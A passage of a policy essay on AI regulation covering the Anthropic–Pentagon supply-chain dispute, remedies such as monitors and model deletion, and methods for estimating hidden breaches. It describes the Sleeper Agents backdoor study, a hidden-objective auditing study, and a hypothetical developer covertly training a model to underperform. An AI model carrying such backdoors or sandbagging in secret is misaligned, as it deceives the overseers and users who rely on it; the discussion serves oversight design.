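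On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

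Anthropic had refused openly, but the government justified the designation partly by predicting that the company would resist covertly. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that a model could contain hidden biases or back doors. In a later filing, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might "surreptitiously" alter a model in advance to suit its own moral judgments, whatever the contract allowed.

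Anthropic answered with declarations from two senior employees, who explained that once Anthropic has delivered a model to a military system, it can't see what users type, change the model or switch it off. To update Claude, it has to supply a whole new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this account and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

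That addresses the worry about sabotage during an operation, but only partly addresses the worry about the next version. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 could have missed it.

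Any supplier could sabotage the models it provides to the government. A supplier with strong moral objections has more motive than most, but a company planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet about its objections. The government should therefore inspect how every supplier trains its models, including suppliers that raised no objections.

Two courts reached different results because the government had used two laws. Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. One of the laws covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that it was aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

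Only the appeals court in Washington, D.C. could review the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court upheld it two to one on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The act covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this risk would exist even if Anthropic's motives were noble. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

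Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions. Frazier (2026) also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

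Staff at rival companies supported Anthropic. Lin's order cites a brief from 38 employees of major AI companies, who warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the Washington case, in their personal capacities, even though their employers could win the contracts that Anthropic lost. OpenAI had announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

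### Why the threat may be weak

The Pentagon's direct purchases gave it fairly little leverage over Anthropic. Its main agreement with the company was worth up to $200 million over two years, a small sum for a leading developer. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue mostly because Hegseth had ordered every military contractor to avoid it. The government later conceded that no statute authorised that part of the order, so the measure that could have crippled the company was unlawful.

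The government also needed the products it was refusing to buy. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the same meeting as the ultimatum, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In April, with the dispute in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and press reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Lin read this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It is also evidence that the government depended on Anthropic. Just Security had pointed out the problem of dependence that spring, and it weakens this threat just as it weakens fines.

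The Pentagon had OpenAI as a second supplier, which made its threat more credible. Governments should test switching suppliers before they need to. Suspending one model does little for public safety if other models can do the same things, as Anthropic argued in June. If a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall the copies.

Forcing an unwilling developer to supply a product has a different weakness, because it depends on the developer's staff. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, the Pentagon would have relied on engineers who thought the work was wrong and whose training decisions are hard for outsiders to check. Some would probably have resigned, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Those who stayed would have had a motive and an opportunity to resist covertly, as the government said it feared. Staff are less likely to resist a demand for honest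 safety records, since many want them too. But even a demand they support can hurt them. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who worked on safety, from its best models.

A developer might threaten to leave the country, but Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that this threat is probably empty in the United States. To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and models. The president can block chip exports without asking Congress, and can freeze transactions with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) if there is an extraordinary threat from abroad. Smugglers move a few thousand chips at a time, while a leading developer would need to move millions. If the company left its chips behind, Washington could press chip makers not to supply replacements,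 and the company would also lose American cloud providers, banks and investors.

The argument is convincing for whole companies, though part of it is legally uncertain. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers a model's weights. Redwood Research concedes that individuals could probably leave with their own money, but doubts they would remember enough to compete.

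China reportedly dealt with that possibility more directly. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. According to press reports in 2026, Chinese authorities then barred two of its founders from leaving China while officials reviewed the sale. Such a restriction is quick, takes the state little effort and requires no proof of a breach. It also puts pressure on people instead of companies, and gives other founders a reason to leave before officials take an interest in them. In the United States and Europe, a government would normally need a criminal case or a court order to stop someone travelling.

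The leading AI developers are based outside the EU, so they can respond to its demands by not selling there. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to go. Europe is a large and rich market, so such threats are usually bluffs. But if a small country demanded access to a developer's records, the developer might well prefer to lose its customers there. The country would have more leverage if it made the demand jointly with its neighbours, because the developer could not then play one against another.

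### Arbitrary and political use

Officials can use these levers without proving a breach, so they can also use them against companies that have done nothing wrong. President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he ordered agencies to drop it. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. The appeals court's majority did not think politics had caused the exclusion it reviewed. Even if the majority is right, its reading of the law leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade group CCIA, says the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

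Arbitrary pressure also makes concealment more attractive. Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses it would not support, and lost its contracts. A less scrupulous developer with the same objections could have signed the agreement, secretly trained its model to perform badly at those tasks and kept the money. If developers lose more by refusing openly than by deceiving, more of them will hide their refusals, and regulators will have to detect them.

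Published criteria would reduce this risk. A government could announce that it will suspend a model if the developer withholds a required test result, denies inspectors access or files a false report. It could also state what the developer must do to end the suspension. Developers would then know that open disagreement alone would not lead to a suspension. The American framework that grew out of the June order has not met this standard so far. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

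A requirement to give reasons helps only if someone checks them. Before using the older supply-chain law, Hegseth had to decide that no less intrusive measure would work and explain to Congress which ones the Pentagon had considered. His letters included the conclusion but not the explanation. Lin treated the omission as a violation, but six congressional committees had received the letters months earlier.

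Courts can be too slow to review measures that take effect within hours. Judge Lin took 17 days to issue a first order, and the appeals court took 200 days to rule. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. American export-control law also exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review, though companies can still bring constitutional claims.

A time limit would suit emergency action better. In American federal courts, an emergency order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days, though the judge can extend it once by the same length for good cause. The same rule for AI models would have let the Commerce Department act on 12 June, then required it to show an independent judge its evidence by 26 June. Officials with a real emergency could meet that deadline. If they suspected a hidden breach but could not yet prove it, they could ask the judge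 to keep the model off the market until the developer handed over the missing records.

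## Supervising a developer after a breach and estimating what was missed

Once a government has the missing records and can prove that a developer hid a breach, it has to supervise a company that has already deceived it. The government has five main options.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who reports to whom | How long it lasts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | The company | The company reports to the regulator | Usually a few years | The company's reports are wrong |
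| Court order | The company, sometimes including its opponent's legal costs | The company reports to the judge, and its opponent can complain | Until the judge ends it | The company follows the wording and defeats the purpose |
| Independent monitor | The company | The monitor reports to prosecutors, a regulator or a judge | Usually two to five years | Staff limit what the monitor sees, or the monitor goes easy on them |
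| Removal of managers | The company | New managers report to the board | Years, or for life | The informal norms stay |
| Deletion of models | The company, which loses what it spent on training | The company swears to the regulator that the models are gone | Permanently | Copies and derived models survive |

### Binding commitments

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can make a developer's commitments legally binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if it relied on misleading information, if the developer breaks its commitments, if the measures don't work or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. These grounds are broad, but officials still have to discover that one applies. Reopening a case is also not a penalty. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure that the Commission requested, but does not expressly mention breaking a commitment that the developer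 offered.

Such commitments can fail when the company reports on its own compliance, as Microsoft's did. To settle a European competition case in 2009, Microsoft promised to show Windows users a screen offering rival web browsers. An update to Windows 7 left the screen out from May 2011 to July 2012, and about 15 million users never saw it. In December 2011, while the screen was still missing, Microsoft told the Commission it was complying. It later blamed a technical error. The Commission fined it €561 million in 2013.

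Anyone who installed the update could have noticed that the screen was missing, yet the failure lasted 14 months. If a developer promised to test its internal models and then stopped, only its own staff would be able to notice. The Commission should therefore accept such promises only if the developer also agrees to supply the raw test records and let inspectors in.

### Apple and the court order

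Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple over its App Store rules. Apple took 30% of most sales of digital goods inside apps and stopped app makers from telling customers about other ways to pay. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to stop prohibiting buttons, links and other messages that sent customers elsewhere to pay. The order took effect in January 2024, after appeals, and Apple notified the court that it had complied. App makers could include a link, but they owed Apple 27% of whatever a customer bought on their website within seven days of following it.

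Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026) reproduces the rulings that followed. Processing a payment cost app makers more than the 3% they saved, so a sale through a link cost them more than one through Apple. Apple's internal documents showed that it knew this. In May 2023 staff had compared two plans. One charged no commission but restricted where links could appear, and staff expected it to reduce Apple's revenue by between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. The other charged 27% but let app makers place links freely, and staff expected it to reduce revenue by tens of millions. Apple adopted both the 27% commission and the restrictions on links. Staff also calculated how many customers would have to abandon a purchase before links stopped being worthwhile for app makers, and discussed how to make a warning screen "scarier".

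Phil Schiller, a senior executive who had sat through the original trial, questioned whether the order allowed a commission. The finance chief, Luca Maestri, wanted one, and the chief executive, Tim Cook, sided with Maestri.

The 27% fee was public, but Apple hid how it had chosen that figure. At hearings in May 2024, Apple's witnesses said that the fee was based on a consultants' study. Alex Roman, a vice-president of finance, testified that Apple had settled on the figure on 16 January 2024. But the documents showed that executives had chosen 27% in July 2023, and the study was dated January 2024. The judge found that Roman had "outright lied under oath" and that Apple had adopted the lies by failing to correct them.

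The judge became suspicious during the hearings and ordered Apple to produce all its documents about the decision. Apple claimed that lawyer–client confidentiality protected more than a third of them, then withdrew about 42% of those claims after reviewing them again. The hearings resumed nine months after they began.

On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Apple had wilfully violated the order. She banned any commission on purchases made through links, and made Apple pay for the outside reviewers who had checked its confidentiality claims and for Epic's legal fees on that issue. She also referred Apple and Roman to the U.S. attorney for possible prosecution for criminal contempt. She did not fine Apple for the violation itself, because Epic had not asked for that. By the time of the ruling, Apple's scheme had run for more than fifteen months. The Daily Record (2026) reported that Apple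 denies violating the order.

In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but reversed the permanent ban on commissions. A civil sanction has to compensate the other side or push the offender to comply, so the offender must be able to end it by complying. A permanent ban was closer to a criminal punishment, which requires a criminal trial. The court suggested that Apple charge nothing until the judge had approved a reasonable fee, perhaps with help from independent experts. This arrangement is a good model for supervising an AI developer, because the company would lose money by delaying instead of earning it, as Apple had under its original scheme.

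On 30 June the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not address what it did (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). In its petition, Apple (2026) argues that contempt requires an order that clearly forbids the exact conduct. Epic replies that this would lead to endless "whack-a-mole" (Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). The federal government's lawyers took neither side but rejected "spirit" as the test (AppleInsider, *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments*, 2026). A coalition led by Utah wants the court to uphold the contempt ruling (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026). The justices will hear the case in January 2027 (AppleInsider, *Supreme Court won't hear Apple & Epic's case until January 2027*, 2026).

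Even if Apple wins on that question, it may still be in contempt, because the appeals court found that two of its restrictions broke the literal wording of the order. For example, Apple allowed only "buttons" whose background matched the page, which made them invisible. But if Apple wins, American judges would have to write much more detailed orders. Suppose a judge told an AI developer not to prevent inspectors from testing a model, and the developer let them send it only one question a minute. Under Apple's standard, that might not be contempt. European officials can avoid this problem because their rules let them specify a minimum speed when they demand access.

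### Boeing's broken settlement

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a flight-control system, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. Prosecutors promised to drop the criminal charge after three years if Boeing improved its programme for preventing and detecting fraud. They did not require an independent monitor, partly because they believed that few employees had been involved. Boeing reported on its own progress instead. (A jury later acquitted the only individual whom prosecutors charged.)

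On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year settlement with prosecutors was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the settlement by failing to design, implement and enforce the compliance programme. Boeing said that it had honoured the terms. The prosecutors' finding concerned the programme, not the panel, but without the accident they might well have let the agreement expire.

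In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second $243.6 million fine, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected to the role of diversity in choosing the monitor and to how little say the court would have. The monitor would have answered to prosecutors, and the terms of Boeing's probation would not have required the company to follow the monitor's advice.

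Under a new deal in May 2025, prosecutors would drop the case and Boeing would spend about $1.1 billion on a fine, compensation for victims' families, and compliance. Boeing would also hire a consultant in place of the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that he disagreed with the government but lacked the power to refuse. Boeing therefore avoided a conviction for the breach, and its supervision was weaker than prosecutors had wanted a year earlier.

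The FAA acted much faster. Within weeks of the accident, it limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month, without having to prove fraud. It kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it to 42.

### Making a monitor useful

A monitor who depends on the company for access can achieve little. After a judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired to fix e-book prices, the court appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor its competition compliance for two years. Apple had to pay his fees, which began at $1,100 an hour. It complained about the fees and about his requests to interview executives, and tried unsuccessfully to have him removed. In 2015 the Justice Department recommended letting the monitoring end, while noting that Apple had never really cooperated with him.

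A monitor who gets on well with the company may be no better. As with auditors, the regulator should choose and pay the monitor, using money from the company.

The monitor also has to be able to use what they find. Microsoft's 2002 settlement of an American competition case created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code and staff. Supervising an AI developer would require something close to this, but the settlement barred the committee's findings from being used as evidence in court. Monitors' reports are also often secret, so outsiders have little evidence of how well monitoring works. In 2017, for example, an appeals court refused to let the public see a monitor's report on the bank HSBC.

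An AI developer's monitor should be able to read alerts as they arrive, question staff without a manager present and report directly to the regulator. The monitor's term should end only when inspectors have checked a random sample of recent decisions and found them sound. If it ends on a fixed date, as Boeing's settlement was due to, the company only has to wait for that date.

### Removing managers and limiting growth

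In 2018, after employees of the bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance. The bank also agreed to replace four directors. The limit stayed in place for more than seven years. In 2020 another regulator banned the former chief executive, John Stumpf, from banking for life, and he paid $17.5 million.

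A similar limit for AI would stop a developer from adding computing power until outsiders had confirmed that it had fixed the problems. This would give managers a strong reason to help the monitor, but it would require reliable records of the company's chips and a law that allowed the limit.

Removing managers is a weaker remedy by itself. The new managers inherit the same engineers, who may hide the next breach as well if an informal norm led them to hide the first. Staff who are loyal to the person removed may resist, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Removal works better when one executive ordered the deception than when everyone shares the habit of hiding breaches.

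### Deleting models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American trade regulator, has made several companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete any model it had developed even partly with the affected photos, and swear within 90 days that it had done so. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar order and a $1.5 million penalty on the weight-loss company WW, over an app that collected children's data.

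Unlike a small fine, deletion takes away what the company gained. But these orders were mostly settlements, so courts have hardly tested the FTC's power to demand deletion. That power comes from laws on deceptive or unfair business practices and children's privacy, and a developer that skipped a safety test wouldn't necessarily have broken any of them.

The size of frontier models makes such orders harder to use. If 0.1% of a model's training data were unlawful, deleting the whole model could destroy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of work and cut off every customer. The developer would know that a regulator would hesitate to order this.

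Deletion is also nearly impossible to verify. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, so a copy fits on a drive the size of a wallet. A developer could also use the model to train a new one before deleting it. A deletion order should therefore cover models trained on the old model's outputs, and the regulator should keep a sealed copy of the old model, both to compare with the developer's later models and to preserve the evidence.

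### How much fraud stays hidden

All of these remedies begin only after somebody discovers a breach. To judge whether its rules as a whole are working, a government also needs to estimate how many breaches it missed, even though successfully concealed breaches leave no record to count.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely, as did investors and the press. Frauds that might have stayed hidden were therefore much more likely to come out.

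Suppose investigators exposed fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of other large companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's clients, then only 3/9, or a third, of the fraud at the other companies came to light. The economists also estimated a third from the real data. They concluded that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

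The result depends on both assumptions. If the new scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's clients, the normal detection rate in the example falls to about 27%, which is why the economists call their figure for hidden fraud a lower bound. If Andersen's clients were one and a half times as likely to commit fraud as other companies, the detection rate rises to 50%. Enron was one of those clients, but the economists found little sign that the rest were unusually dishonest.

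Expecting regulators to catch a third of AI developers' hidden breaches would be optimistic. Fraud at public companies is easier to expose, because those companies have had compulsory audits for decades and investors can profit by exposing it. There are too few frontier developers to estimate how many breaches are missed by comparing groups of developers, but a regulator could compare individual decisions, such as model releases. If ordinary supervision finds breaches in 2% of releases, and a thorough examination of randomly chosen releases finds them in 6%, ordinary supervision is catching at most a third.

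### When fewer reports are bad news

A fall in incident reports is as hard to interpret as a low number. If California receives 40 one year and 20 the next, developers may have had half as many incidents, or they may have had the same number and reported half as many of them. The law is working well in the first case and failing in the second. A rise is just as ambiguous, because better protection for whistleblowers would expose more breaches even if developers were behaving better.

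Random inspections help to separate the two explanations, because inspectors are equally likely to pick a decision whether or not anyone reported it. If they examine 200 decisions a year and the number of breaches they find falls from ten to four, developers have probably improved, but with numbers that small the fall could still be luck. A fall from 50 to 20 in samples of 1,000 would be much more convincing.

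Inspectors can also miss breaches in the files they read. A second team can recheck some of the files without knowing what the first team concluded. If the second team finds breaches in files that the first team passed, the regulator knows its figures are too low. However, both teams may miss the same breaches, especially if they had the same training.

Planted test cases partly solve the problem of estimating what was missed, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. In 2015 a leaked report on American airport security revealed that undercover investigators had got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's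 weights or training data, failed.

A regulator could hide 20 false records in files that its inspectors were about to read. If they caught 12, their detection rate would be 60%, and if they had also found 30 real breaches, the estimated total would be 30/0.6 = 50. With only 20 planted records, a true total anywhere from about 38 to 78 would be plausible. The estimate will be too low if real breaches are harder to spot than planted ones, which they probably are, since an engineer hiding a failed test knows the company's systems better than an official does.

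### Estimating breaches from two sources

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A regulator with two separate sources of information about breaches can use the same method, called capture-recapture.

Suppose inspectors find 20 breaches, insiders report 15, and five appear on both lists. Insiders reported five of the inspectors' 20, or a quarter. If they also reported a quarter of all breaches, their 15 reports imply a total of 15/0.25 = 60. In general,

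total = (found by inspectors × reported by insiders) / found by both = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60.

The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different breaches, so another 30 remain undiscovered.

Because the overlap is so small, chance affects the estimate a lot. If three breaches had appeared on both lists, the estimate would have been 100; with eight, it would have been about 38. Officials also need to recognise when two reports describe the same breach, which is difficult if a tip is vague.

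A larger problem is that the method assumes the two sources are independent. If inspectors follow up insiders' tips, more breaches will appear on both lists. With an overlap of ten, the estimate would fall to 30 and make the system look twice as effective. A regulator should therefore leave out any breach that inspectors found because of a tip, or use only inspections that it chose at random. Conversely, if insiders don't bother to report breaches that inspectors already know about, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. With an overlap of two, it would be 150.

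Some breaches are also easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 60 careless breaches, of which inspectors find a third and insiders report a quarter. On average, that produces the numbers in the example. Now add 500 breaches that two trusted people hid perfectly. Neither source finds any of them, so the lists don't change and the estimate is still 60. Capture-recapture can estimate how many breaches inspectors and insiders could have found, but not how many neither could find.

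A third source can reduce this error if it misses violations for different reasons than the first two. Electricity and cloud-computing records, for example, might reveal a large training run that insiders would not report and inspectors did not know to look for. With three lists, statisticians can also test whether two of them overlap more than they would if they were independent.

A regulator should also record who revealed each breach first. Outsiders were the first to make both the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki edits public. If developers start revealing most of their serious incidents before anyone else does, that is better evidence of honesty than a low total, provided they aren't padding the figures with trivial reports. The regulator should also record how old each breach was when it was discovered. That age should fall over the years as detection improves, although the first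 thorough inspections will probably raise it by uncovering old breaches.
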